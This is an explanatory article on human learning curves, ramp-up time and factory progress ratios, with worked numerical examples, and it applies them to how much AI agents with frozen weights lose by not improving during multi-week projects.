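# Human learning curves and ramp-up time on new jobs and projects, and what they imply for AI agents that do not learn

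## What does it mean to say that output comes from learning on the job?

Learning on the job is the gain in speed or quality that people make by doing a piece of work, beyond the skill they had when they started. Psychologists have tracked it in laboratory exercises, and economists have tracked it in company output records. These measurements can help estimate how much less a capable worker would finish in a month if they kept all their general skill but stayed at their first-day level of performance.

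No healthy person works like that, so the question is hypothetical for people, but it comes close to describing AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Most agents run on a model that does not change while it is in use, so practice does not improve the model itself.

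### Learning curves in an ordinary job

Replacing car windshields is a convenient example because one person usually does the job and the finished work is easy to count. In *Tenure and output*, Shaw and Lazear (2008) studied workers at an autoglass company and found that output rose very steeply over the first eight months, ending 53 percent higher. Earlier research had used wage growth as a stand-in for productivity growth, but Shaw and Lazear had data on each worker's output as well as wages, so they could measure productivity directly.

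A *learning curve* is the relation between experience and performance. Experience here means time in the job, though other studies count practice trials or units made. *Ramp-up time* is the time a newcomer needs to reach the output of established colleagues. For the windshield workers, it is roughly eight months if ramp-up ends when the steep climb in output does. Studies define the end of ramp-up differently, so their ramp-up times may not be comparable. The *starting share* is a newcomer's initial output as a fraction of the output they finally reach. If the windshield workers levelled off at 53 percent above their initial output, their starting share was 1/1.53, or about 65 percent.

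If slow workers quit early, average output rises with time in the job even when nobody improves. Records that follow the same people are therefore better evidence of learning than averages across a workforce.

Factory studies often summarise the curve in one number, the *progress ratio*, which is the unit cost or time after cumulative output doubles divided by its value before. On an "80% curve" the ratio is 0.8, so if the first unit takes ten hours, the second takes eight and the fourth takes 6.4. Each further 20 percent reduction requires cumulative output to double again, so improvement is quick at first and slow later.

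### The learning multiplier and the learning share

The output a worker would lose by never learning depends on how much of the learning curve falls within the project, which the usual terms do not capture. With a starting share of 65 percent, a worker who never learned would lose less than 35 percent of the first month's output, because a worker who does learn is also still low on the curve that month.

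This reference defines two measures of how much output comes from learning on the job, neither of which is standard in the research literature. The *learning multiplier* is a person's total output over a project divided by what they would have produced at their first-day speed throughout. The *learning share* is the fraction of total output that would be missing without learning during the project, which equals 1 − 1/multiplier.

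Suppose an insurer hires a claims handler for four weeks to clear a backlog. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the handler's speed changes only between weeks.

| Week | Claims settled, with learning | Claims settled at first-week speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 160 |

The learning multiplier is 280 divided by 160, or 1.75, so the handler who learns settles 75 percent more claims than the one who does not. The learning share is the difference of 120 claims divided by 280, or 43 percent, so the handler who does not learn settles 43 percent fewer. The two figures are easy to mix up, but both describe the same gap.

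The multiplier is also how many times as long a non-learner takes to do the same work. At 40 claims a week, a non-learner needs seven weeks for 280 claims, which is 1.75 times the learner's four weeks. This holds for any set of numbers. If Q is the learner's total output, r is first-day speed and T is the length of the project, then the multiplier M is Q / (r × T). The non-learner's time for the same output is Q / r, which equals M × T.

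As long as output never goes above its final level, the multiplier cannot exceed 1 divided by the starting share. If the handler's top speed is 100 claims a week, the starting share is 40 percent, so the multiplier stays below 2.5 and the learning share below 60 percent, however long the project lasts. For the windshield workers, the limits are about 1.53 and 35 percent. The longer a project is relative to the ramp-up time, the closer it comes to these limits, so a one-month project within an eight-month ramp-up would stay well below them.

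The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose the handler's 40 claims in the first week were 6 on Monday, then 7, 8, 9, and 10 on Friday. Working at first-day speed, the handler would process 120 claims over the twenty working days. The multiplier rises to 2.33 and the learning share to 57 percent, for the same person and the same 280 claims. In many jobs, people spend the first day on passwords and introductions, so using that day as the baseline would inflate the figure further. The first stretch of real work is probably a fairer baseline, but an estimate is hard to interpret unless the baseline is given.

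The conversion into time also assumes that more of the same effort gets the work done. A backlog of claims fits that assumption well. But someone stuck at first-day performance might never finish a project that requires insights that come only with familiarity. For that kind of work, the multiplier understates how much not learning matters.

### Prior skill, learning and the work record

By the third week, the handler draws on prior skill, learning during the project and the work record. Her prior skill is that she could already read a policy and calculate a settlement when she arrived. During the project she has learned which garages pad their invoices, and she no longer looks up the codes on the claim form. The work record consists of the settled claims, the letters and her notes on open cases, all stored on the insurer's computer.

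Her output for the month depends on her prior skill, the record of her work, and what she learns on the job. If she lost only the learning every night, she would settle about 160 claims instead of 280. If she also lost the work record, so that every morning she had to start the previous day's settlements over, she would end the month with one day's work, about eight claims. Without her prior skill, she would settle none. An agent that can read its own files still has its training, which serves as prior skill, and whatever it saved, so a person who forgot all three overnight is the wrong comparison for it.

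A popular image of AI agents blurs this distinction. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani repeats the AI company Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the engineers are still trained. If the last shift left its code and a decent handover note, the next one loses little beyond what the last shift learned.

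Agents do leave such notes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that regularly write notes to files and read them back. In one demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon video game over thousands of steps. It kept tallies of its progress in training its Pokémon, maps of the regions it had explored, and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. After each reset, it read the notes and continued playing.

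Notes on attacks that work are a record of something learned, so learning and the work record overlap. When the claims handler writes down the names of the garages that pad their invoices, she puts some of what she has learned into the files, where a successor could use it. Her speed with the claim form is harder to hand over. Psychologists have long distinguished these two kinds of learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with human cognition, lists *procedural learning*, the acquisition of skills through practice, as a separate ability and notes that in humans it can work independently of learning facts. It cites, among other research, a 1980 study by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire in which people with amnesia could still acquire and retain a pattern-analysing skill. An agent with good notes and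 an unchanging model is in roughly the opposite position, because it has the facts of the project at hand but has not become quicker through practice.

### Terms for AI agents

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and *frozen weights* do not change while the model is in use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, write that a deployed agent is in practice "as capable on its last day as it was on its first". They say this is because updating the weights takes training infrastructure, risks damaging abilities the model already has, and requires new evaluation and safety checks every time. Their company sells an external memory for agents, so they have an interest in this explanation. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives much the same explanation and also presents an external memory as the remedy. But Burnell and colleagues, who promote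 no such product in their framework, also observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them.

There are exceptions in experimental research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The newspaper found no independent replication. Every session also began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build up as they would in an agent that gets better at its job week by week.

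The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model was trained on. The company's current models have windows of one million tokens, a token being a word or part of one. A model can adapt to the text in its window, so after a correction early in a session it may avoid the same mistake for the rest of the session. Within a session, then, an agent with frozen weights can do some learning, unlike the agent in the four-week example. But accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, and Osmani expects that no window in the foreseeable future will hold even a 24-hour run.

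When the context window is nearly full, software can replace its contents with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that summarizing too aggressively can lose details that turn out to matter later. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argues that such losses keep models from improving the way human employees do.

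*Continual learning* is lasting improvement of an AI system from its experience in use, by weight updates or by other means. A system can fail to improve or fail to keep the improvement. Burnell and colleagues call it a learning failure when a system can recall its old knowledge but cannot update it, and a memory failure when it takes in something new and later loses it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests for lasting storage with questions such as the name of a person met the day before. It gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a score of zero, and found that GPT-5, from 2025, also lacked any appreciable ability to store new information lastingly.

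Tablan and colleagues offer an example of the "other means". Their agents attempted 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each, and wrote a short rule into a searchable store after every attempt. The weights never changed. When one model, Mistral Large, was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without the store. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the model without the store. However, the agent then retried the same task it had been given the solution to, so an unknown part of the larger gain comes from recalling the answer rather than getting better at banking work.

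A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The commonly used figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time and finds the time at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which could outweigh a learning multiplier of 1.75.

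METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but each task is new to them. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Such a *low-context worker* is skilled but at the start of the project's learning curve, so a time horizon measures agents against newcomers rather than established staff.

METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A good work record would supply part of that knowledge. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, about two working days, so its time horizons do not yet cover projects of several weeks.

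A newcomer has far more time to improve over several weeks than over two days. An agent that matched the newcomer at the start would fall behind by the learning multiplier unless its notes or speed made up the difference. If the learning share of such projects is 5 percent, this handicap hardly matters, but if it is 40 percent, success on day-long tasks poorly predicts what an agent can finish in a month.

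## How does a person's speed change with practice on one task?

The cleanest measurements of learning come from laboratories, where psychologists time each attempt as a person repeats one small task many times. The time per attempt almost always falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. There are two competing formulas for this decline. They can be hard to tell apart over the first few dozen attempts, but they predict different amounts of further improvement, which matters for a project lasting weeks.

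### The power law of practice

The formula with the longer run as the accepted one is the *power law of practice*:

time = A + B(N + E)^(−a)

Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, explain the symbols with the example of making cigars. The formula gives the time taken to make the Nth cigar. A is the time a cigar would take after endless practice, and B is the part of the time that practice can remove. E is earlier experience, expressed as a number of cigars. The exponent a, usually between 0 (no learning) and 1, sets how fast the time falls.

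Suppose a warehouse worker folds cartons, with A = 20 seconds, B = 40 seconds, a = 0.5 and no earlier experience. Her first carton takes 60 seconds, her fourth 40, her sixteenth 30 and her hundredth 24. The gap between her time and the 20-second floor halves over the 3 cartons after the first, again over the next 12, and again over the next 48. Her starting share is a third (20/60). A colleague whose earlier experience is worth 15 cartons (E = 15) takes 30 seconds to fold his first, so his starting share is two thirds.

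If A and E are both zero, every doubling of N multiplies the time by the same number, 2^(−a). That number is the progress ratio used in factory studies, so an 80% curve is a power law with an exponent a of about 0.32. Curves for laboratory tasks can be steeper. Roessingh and Hilburn mention a data set from 1963 with an exponent of 0.81, so each doubling of practice cut the time by 43%.

Researchers came to treat the formula as a law after Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom published a comparison of 15 experiments in 1981. The tasks included motor skills, simple decisions about things seen or remembered, complex routines and problem solving. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the times across the participants in each experiment and found that the power law fitted better than an exponential curve in all 15. Explaining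 the power law became a requirement for several later theories of how people acquire skills.

The standard example of improvement that lasts for years is a 1959 study by the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman of women who made cigars with a machine. Their time per cigar fell for about two years, until it was close to the shortest cycle the machine allowed, so the levelling-off is weak evidence of the women's own limits. Crossman compared workers with different amounts of experience instead of following the same workers over time, so some of the apparent improvement may come from slow workers leaving early.

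### The exponential alternative

An exponential learning curve has the form

time = A + B·e^(−rN)

where A is again the floor, B the initial gap above it and r the learning rate. The formulas differ in how fast the remaining gap closes. Under an exponential, each attempt removes the same proportion of whatever gap is left. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment*, a study of how people learn to explore unfamiliar objects, gives the example of a learner who picks up 20 percent of what remains on every trial. If the carton folder learned like that, her 40-second gap would shrink to 32 seconds, then 25.6, and to about 4 after ten more cartons.

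Under the power law, each carton closes a smaller proportion of the remaining gap than the one before. With an exponent of 0.5, the second carton closes 29 percent of the gap left by the first, the eleventh closes 5 percent of the gap left by the tenth, and the 101st closes only half a percent of the gap left by the 100th. Evans and colleagues describe this as a depletion of the ability to learn. It could happen if several learning processes run at different speeds, because the fast ones finish early and only the slow ones continue.

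The two formulas also differ for people who arrive with experience. Under both, earlier practice makes the initial gap smaller. Under the exponential, an experienced person closes that gap at the same proportional rate as a beginner, but under the power law the rate is slower because it falls with practice. The colleague who starts at 30 seconds needs 48 more cartons to halve his 10-second gap, while the beginner needed 3 to halve hers. A skilled person joining a new project would thus have less to learn under either formula, but would learn it more slowly under the power law.

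In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort compared the formulas on 40 data sets, containing 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged across people before fitting, but Heathcote and his co-authors fitted each person and experimental condition separately. The exponential fitted better than the power law in every unaveraged data set, though not for every person. Evans and colleagues report that it fitted better for most participants and conditions across the 17 data sets they revisited.

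Three of the 2018 paper's four authors also wrote the 2000 paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Anglim's doctoral thesis, *Strategies in Skill Acquisition* (2011), provides a partial check with three studies of people practising text editing. The power law fitted the group averages better, but the exponential fitted individuals significantly better in two of the three studies.

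### Why averages look like power laws

An average of exponential curves need not be exponential. For example, two hypothetical carton folders might both start out taking 40 seconds longer per carton than the fastest time they can reach. One halves that gap every 5 cartons and the other every 40.

| Cartons since the first | Fast learner's gap (seconds) | Slow learner's gap (seconds) | Average gap (seconds) | Fall in the average over the last ten cartons |
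|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | |
| 10 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 45% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 28.3 | 15.4 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 12.2 | 21% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 17% |

With every ten cartons, the fast learner closes 75 percent of her remaining gap and the slow learner closes 16 percent. These rates stay constant, but their average gap shrinks by 45 percent per ten cartons at first and only 17 percent by the end, which is the falling rate of a power law. The rate falls because both learners contribute to the early improvement, but by the thirtieth carton the fast one has almost nothing left to gain, so nearly all further improvement comes from the slow one.

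With two learners, the average eventually settles into the slow learner's exponential. In a large group with many different rates, the slowdown can go on much longer. If the learning rates follow a gamma distribution (a family of curves often used for positive quantities) with shape k and rate θ, the average of e^(−rN) is (θ/(θ + N))^k. This is exactly a power law with exponent k and an E of θ, even though each person in the group learns exponentially and has no earlier experience.

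A study of surgical training, *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, shows a similar change of shape in real data. Three groups tied knots with keyhole surgery instruments, and each participant repeated the task 69 times in a row. A single exponential fitted most of the individual curves better than a two-phase model, which adds a fast exponential to a slow one, but the two-phase model fitted the group curves better. A reader who saw only the group curves might wrongly conclude that most trainees learn in two phases.

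Dropouts can distort practice curves, just as they can distort averages across a workforce. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, tracked how often pupils got a given musical pitch right. Average correctness rose from 65.6 percent on the first attempt to 70.4 percent on the fifth and 72.7 percent on the thirtieth. But only 11.8 percent of the practice sequences reached thirty attempts, so the study recalculated the curve using only those sequences, which kept the sample the same at every point.

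### Slow starts and better methods

Both formulas make the biggest gain come at the very start. People sometimes spend a while getting nowhere first, and Evans and colleagues added a term to allow for that:

time = A + B(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

τ (tau) sets the length of the delay. When τ is zero, the formula is the ordinary exponential. When τ is large, it makes up most of the denominator for the first attempts, so the time barely changes until e^(rN) is no longer small compared with τ. Suppose τ is 9, the initial gap is 40 seconds, and e^(rN) doubles every five cartons. The gap shrinks by 3.6 seconds over the first five cartons, 5.6 over the next five, then 7.2, 7.5, 6.2 and 4.3. This formula is called the *delayed exponential*, and its graph is S-shaped.

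Evans and colleagues fitted ordinary and delayed versions of the exponential and the power law to the 17 data sets. An extra term makes a formula more flexible, so they compared the four by how well each should predict data it had not been fitted to. The delayed exponential did best in 11 data sets, the ordinary exponential in 4, the delayed power law in 2, and the ordinary power law in none. The delayed power law's two data sets were both mental arithmetic, and one of those results was very tentative.

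One cause of a delay is that people change their method. In alphabet arithmetic, participants check statements such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions, they remember the answer and stop counting. Evans and colleagues also examined a 2004 experiment by Timothy Rickard in which 71 percent of the practice series contained the sharp drop in response time that this kind of switch produces. In about half of all the series, people occasionally went back to the slower method after switching. The delayed exponential described these data better than the other three formulas, but Evans and colleagues still judged it inadequate because no smooth curve can follow repeated jumps between methods.

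New methods can also carry people far past what looked like their limit. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) followed one person who could at first repeat back about 7 digits after hearing them once. After about 250 hours of practice, he could repeat 80. He had learned to code the digits in meaningful groups, many of them as running times. A curve fitted to his early sessions could not have accounted for this method because he had not yet invented it.

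Anglim tested whether learning curves are full of steps, as such cases suggest and several researchers had argued. His participants could move through a text one character at a time or use shortcuts that jumped a whole word. He recorded every key press and calculated what share used the more sophisticated methods. Individuals often switched methods abruptly, but their completion times rarely changed abruptly. Most switches came early, when people were improving in other ways too. The time saved was often small compared with the ordinary variation between trials, and a new method often took several trials to give its full benefit.

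In the third study, Anglim gave some participants extra instructions on a better method halfway through practice. They changed methods more abruptly than people who found the shortcuts themselves, and their performance got sharply worse at first. With more practice, they became about as fast as those who got no extra instructions. For this task, at least, people still needed to practise the better method after being told about it.

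Performance can stall or get worse for other reasons. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) analysed long practice on a simple assembly task and found slumps and breakthroughs that a smooth curve misses. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill and their surroundings. Such a mismatch might arise if a workbench were laid out for someone working slowly. More practice of the same movements would then help little until someone rearranged the parts.

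### Forecasts from early practice

Suppose a supervisor times the carton folder on her first, fourth and sixteenth cartons and gets 60, 40 and 30 seconds. Both the power law given earlier, with its floor of 20 seconds, and an ordinary exponential fit all three times exactly. The exponential has a floor of 29.9 seconds, and the gap between her time and that floor shrinks by about 30 percent with each carton.

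| Carton | Power law (seconds) | Exponential (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| 16 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 21.3 | 29.9 |

The curves differ by two seconds on the eighth carton, which ordinary variation could easily hide. By the thousandth, the power law predicts about 169 cartons an hour and the exponential about 120. The starting share is 33 percent under the power law and 50 percent under the exponential. The same three measurements therefore allow the learning multiplier to approach 3 under the power law but not to exceed 2 under the exponential.

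The exponential and the power law can differ much more on real data. Evans and colleagues show both fits for one person learning to press a complicated sequence of keys. The exponential gives a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice, a speed-up of nearly four times. The power law gives 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, a speed-up of about 145 times. Nobody can press such a sequence in 0.11 seconds, and Evans and colleagues also consider 15.9 seconds implausibly high for the first trial. They conclude that power laws are likely to mislead in any practical use.

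Roessingh and Hilburn had reached a similar view while looking for a way to predict how well trainee pilots would perform at the end of a course. When Roessingh built the power law into a training device, it predicted later performance poorly, although in published studies it typically accounted for 90 to 100 percent of the variation in people's times.

They blame the way researchers had measured the fit. If A and E are zero, taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log(time) = log(B) − a·log(N), which is easy to fit. But taking logarithms also shrinks the errors, and does so unevenly. If the formula predicts 50 seconds, observations of 75 and 25 seconds both differ from the prediction by 50 percent. On the logarithmic scale, the differences are 11 and 18 percent. A formula can therefore fit the logarithms almost perfectly and still be far off in seconds. Roessingh and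 Hilburn think Newell and Rosenbloom's impressive figures probably describe the fit to the logarithms, though they inferred this without confirming it.

The exponential can also forecast badly. It predicts little further improvement once the early gains fade, which is too pessimistic if the person is still learning in a slower way. The carton folder may be stuck at 30 seconds, or she may be about to discover a better fold, and sixteen cartons are too few to tell.

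### From repeated tasks to months of work

The tasks behind these curves are very short. In the experiments that Evans and colleagues reanalysed, the typical first attempt took about 0.4 seconds in one test of memory search and 5.4 seconds for the sequences of key presses. A person could make more than 5,000 five-second attempts in a working day, but someone on a project writes the weekly report only about four times a month.

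It is also unclear what N should count in a project. Laboratory participants see the same item repeatedly, while a claims handler sees the same form each time but a different accident. Her work involves many skills, which she practises at different rates and learns at different speeds. She might know the form's codes within days but still be learning in her second month which garages inflate their invoices.

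The arithmetic of averaging also applies to such a mixture. The two learners in the earlier table could instead be two parts of one person's job, one learned quickly and the other slowly. Her total time above the floor is the sum of the two columns, and it shrinks at the same falling rate as their average did. The power-law shape is an artefact when a psychologist is studying how one skill develops, but it is a real property of the total time, which is what someone forecasting the whole job needs. Individual skills could therefore follow exponentials while a varied job improves more like a power law, with quick early gains followed by a long period of slower ones. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of these experiments tested it on a real job.

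Laboratory experiments also lack many of the obstacles to learning at work. Participants usually find out at once whether they were right, whereas a poor design decision at work may not cause trouble for weeks. Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear when people can rest and have been taught the best strategy at the start, as is typical in controlled experiments. A newcomer on a project may have to find the best strategy alone, or may never find it. Evans and colleagues expect some people outside the laboratory to slow down from fatigue, stall until they find a better method, or improve suddenly after an insight.

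The curves describe speed on tasks that people do at their own pace and to a fixed standard of accuracy. Roessingh and Hilburn point out that a pilot flying a circuit around an airfield has to follow the controllers' instructions, so the time per circuit hardly depends on skill. Much project work is similar, because people wait for approvals, deliveries and each other. Practice would not shorten those waits, so learning can save a smaller share of total time than a laboratory curve suggests. But a newcomer who learns to make fewer mistakes may save the project a good deal of rework, and the curves omit that saving because they hold accuracy fixed.

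Anderson (1982), which presents a theory of how people turn facts into skills, estimates that a person needs at least 100 hours of learning and practice to become reasonably proficient in any significant cognitive skill. This rough figure may be the most useful one for how long learning takes. It equals two and a half full working weeks, a large part of a one-month project. But it applies to a skill learned from scratch, and employers mostly hire people who already have the main skills for the job. We need records of actual work to find out how much such people still improve, and over how many weeks.

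## How fast do factories and teams improve, and where is what they learn stored?

Some of the longest records of improvement at work come from factories, which count both their products and the hours they pay for. But a factory's learning curve covers the whole plant, including its engineers, tools, drawings and suppliers, so the hours per product can fall steeply even if the workers on the floor hardly get any quicker. A newcomer lacks the existing staff's skill but can use the improved tools, so we need to know where the improvement is stored as well as how large it is.

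### Wright's curve

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, which related the labour in each aircraft to the number built. Labour fell by 20 percent with every doubling of that number. Later researchers usually write the relation as

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

This is the power law of individual practice without the terms for a floor and earlier experience. The National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) gives the same formula and reports that it holds for a wide variety of products in many industries.

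As with individual practice, the progress ratio is 2 raised to the negative of the exponent, here 2^(−b), so an 80% curve has a b of about 0.32.

Suppose a workshop builds rowing boats on an 80% curve and its first boat takes 1,000 hours.

| Boats built | Hours for the latest boat | Total hours | Learning multiplier | Learning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 640 | 3,142 | 1.27 | 21% |
| 10 | 477 | 6,315 | 1.58 | 37% |
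| 100 | 227 | 32,650 | 3.06 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 108 | 158,700 | 6.30 | 84% |

A hundred boats take about 33 times the labour of the first, instead of 100 times. The multiplier keeps growing because the formula sets no lower limit on the labour per boat. In the windshield shop, output levelled off and the multiplier could not pass 1.53. A real workshop would reach some limit too, so the bottom row is the least reliable.

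How much a team improves depends heavily on how many times it has repeated the task. A team that prepares one board report a week is still in the top row after a month, even if it learns as fast per report as Wright's aircraft builders did per plane.

The starting point also matters. If the workshop had already built ten similar boats and all that experience carried over, the first boat of a new order would take 462 hours. Over the next hundred boats, the multiplier would be 1.62 instead of 3.06, because the workshop would already have made its quickest gains on the same curve.

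Published curves also differ in what they measure, so two reports of an "80% curve" can imply quite different amounts of labour. Wright's curve described the average cost of all units made so far, not the cost of the latest one. If the average follows an 80% curve, the hundred boats take an average of 227 hours each, or 22,700 hours in total, which is nearly a third less than in the table.

### How much progress ratios vary

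Wright's 80 percent was close to typical, but progress ratios vary widely. In *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity* (1984), John Dutton and Annie Thomas drew on more than 200 studies of these curves and collected 108 progress ratios from field studies. The most common value was 81 to 82 percent, but the ratios ran from about 55 percent to slightly above 100 percent. A ratio above 100 percent means that costs rise as output accumulates. Linda Argote and Dennis Epple used the same collection in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (1990) to show how much organisations differ in their rates of learning.

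Strategos, a manufacturing consultancy, cites another compilation, the business scholar Pankaj Ghemawat's collection of 97 academic studies. Most of the ratios were between 60 and 90 percent, and the average was about 85 percent. This summary is second-hand, but it roughly agrees with the earlier collection.

Small differences in the ratio add up over a long run. For the same hundred boats, the totals would be:

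| Progress ratio | b | Hours for the hundredth boat | Total hours | Learning multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 497 | 58,100 | 1.72 |
| 85% | 0.23 | 340 | 43,800 | 2.29 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 227 | 32,650 | 3.06 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 94 | 17,800 | 5.62 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 34 | 9,500 | 10.5 |

The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko (1995) compared learning curves from many settings and report a similarly wide range of total gains. Some solo activities improve by only a few percent, while group activities such as assembling airframes have improved tenfold. On an 80% curve, a tenfold gain takes nearly 1,300 units. Groups may gain more partly because they have more to improve. An assembler working alone can get faster at riveting, but a plant can also redesign the part to need fewer rivets.

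Managers have often treated the 80% curve as a universal rule. In *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology* (1984), Dutton, Thomas and Butler trace the idea from aircraft manufacture after the First World War to management consulting after the Second. They found that applied researchers frequently ignored the conditions that the leading theoretical studies had attached to it. Learning rates vary so widely that 80% is a weak guess for an unmeasured workplace.

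### How much of the curve comes from practice?

A curve of cost against cumulative output shows only a correlation. Cumulative output never falls, so cost reductions from anything else that improves over the years will also appear to come from experience. Causation can also run backwards, because a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more, which makes cumulative output grow faster.

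Dutton and Thomas sort the causes of improvement by whether they arise inside or outside the firm, and by whether they come with continued production or take deliberate effort. In the boat workshop, the builders get faster at fitting planks by fitting more of them. The owner might also make a deliberate effort, such as paying an engineer to design a mould. From outside, a supplier's better saws might arrive as the old ones wear out, or the owner might send someone to study a rival's methods. All four would lower the hours per boat, but only the first is practice like that in the laboratory experiments.

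The effects of deliberate spending are especially easy to mistake for those of practice because much of the spending comes at the start, when the learning curve is steepest. Jovanovic and Nyarko list training the workforce, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment running, all of which have a lasting effect on productivity. They still conclude from the large number of real cases and experiments that learning by doing matters a lot.

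The American Liberty ships, cargo ships built during the Second World War, seemed to avoid several of these problems. Shipyards built more than 2,700 of them to a largely standard design. The government needed them whatever they cost, so falling costs are unlikely to have caused the orders. Output per worker rose substantially, and economists came to cite the programme as a leading example of learning by doing.

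In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997 working paper, published in 2001), Peter Thompson used historical records that earlier researchers had not had, and concluded that several assumptions behind the learning explanation were wrong. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with capital equipment per worker, while ship quality fell. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures.

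Ignoring new equipment can make learning look much faster than it was. Suppose labour per ship falls from 1,000 to 400 units while cumulative output doubles three times. The progress ratio appears to be the cube root of 0.4, or 74 percent. If new cranes alone would have cut labour to 700 units, learning explains only the fall from 700 to 400, and the ratio is 83 percent. Over a hundred ships, a yard that never learned would need about 4.5 times as much total labour as one that learned at the 74 percent rate, but only about 2.6 times as much as one that learned at the 83 percent rate.

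The fractures raise a different problem, because a yard that saves hours by welding carelessly is building a worse ship, not learning to build the same ship faster. The people who sail or repair the ship have to deal with the defects. Laboratory studies of practice usually hold accuracy to a fixed standard, but workplace output records often include no measure of quality.

Thompson's results still leave room for some learning at the yards. Equipment and experience are also hard to separate completely, because a yard may discover that it needs another crane only by building ships, and its workers then have to learn to use it. But a welder hired after the crane was installed could benefit from it without having built the earlier ships.

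### Do organisations forget?

If knowledge sits partly in people, a plant should lose some of it when people leave or go for months without doing a task. Economists call this loss *organisational forgetting*. As Michael Lapré describes in a chapter on organisational learning curves, researchers have extended the power curve to allow for it by giving recent experience more weight than old experience. A common way to do so is

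experience this month = λ × experience last month + units made this month

where λ (lambda) is the fraction retained from one month to the next. With λ = 1, the formula simply counts all units ever made, as Wright's curve does.

In a 1990 paper, Argote, Epple and Sara Beckman estimated that the Liberty shipyards retained about 75 percent of their experience from one month to the next. At that rate, 3.2 percent of the experience a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end.

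Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found a slower loss of experience at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. Labour per aircraft fell early in the programme but later rose, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain because it predicts that labour falls as cumulative output grows. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its production experience a year, or roughly 4 percent a month. He pointed to turnover and layoffs as a likely reason.

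The two rates have very different consequences. Suppose a plant on an 80% learning curve makes ten units a month and then stops for a year.

| | 25% lost per month | 4% lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Most experience the plant can accumulate | 40 units | 250 units |
| Experience left after the one-year stop | 3.2% | 61% |
| Rise in labour per unit after the stop | 204% | 17% |

The limit in the first row exists because the plant eventually loses as much experience each month as it gains. With 25 percent lost per month, experience stops growing at the equivalent of four months' output, so labour per unit stops falling.

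A plant's costs might level off because it forgets as fast as it learns, or because it has little left to learn. Wright's formula sets no lower limit on costs, so a researcher who uses it may mistake such a limit for forgetting. A rise in cost, like the one at Lockheed, is stronger evidence of forgetting than a plateau, but it can also have other causes, such as a change to a more complicated version of the product.

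Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated much less forgetting at the shipyards than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate may well be zero. He built a new data set from primary records at the US National Archives, which allowed him to control for changes in the mix of products, try other forms of the learning curve and examine the connection with labour turnover.

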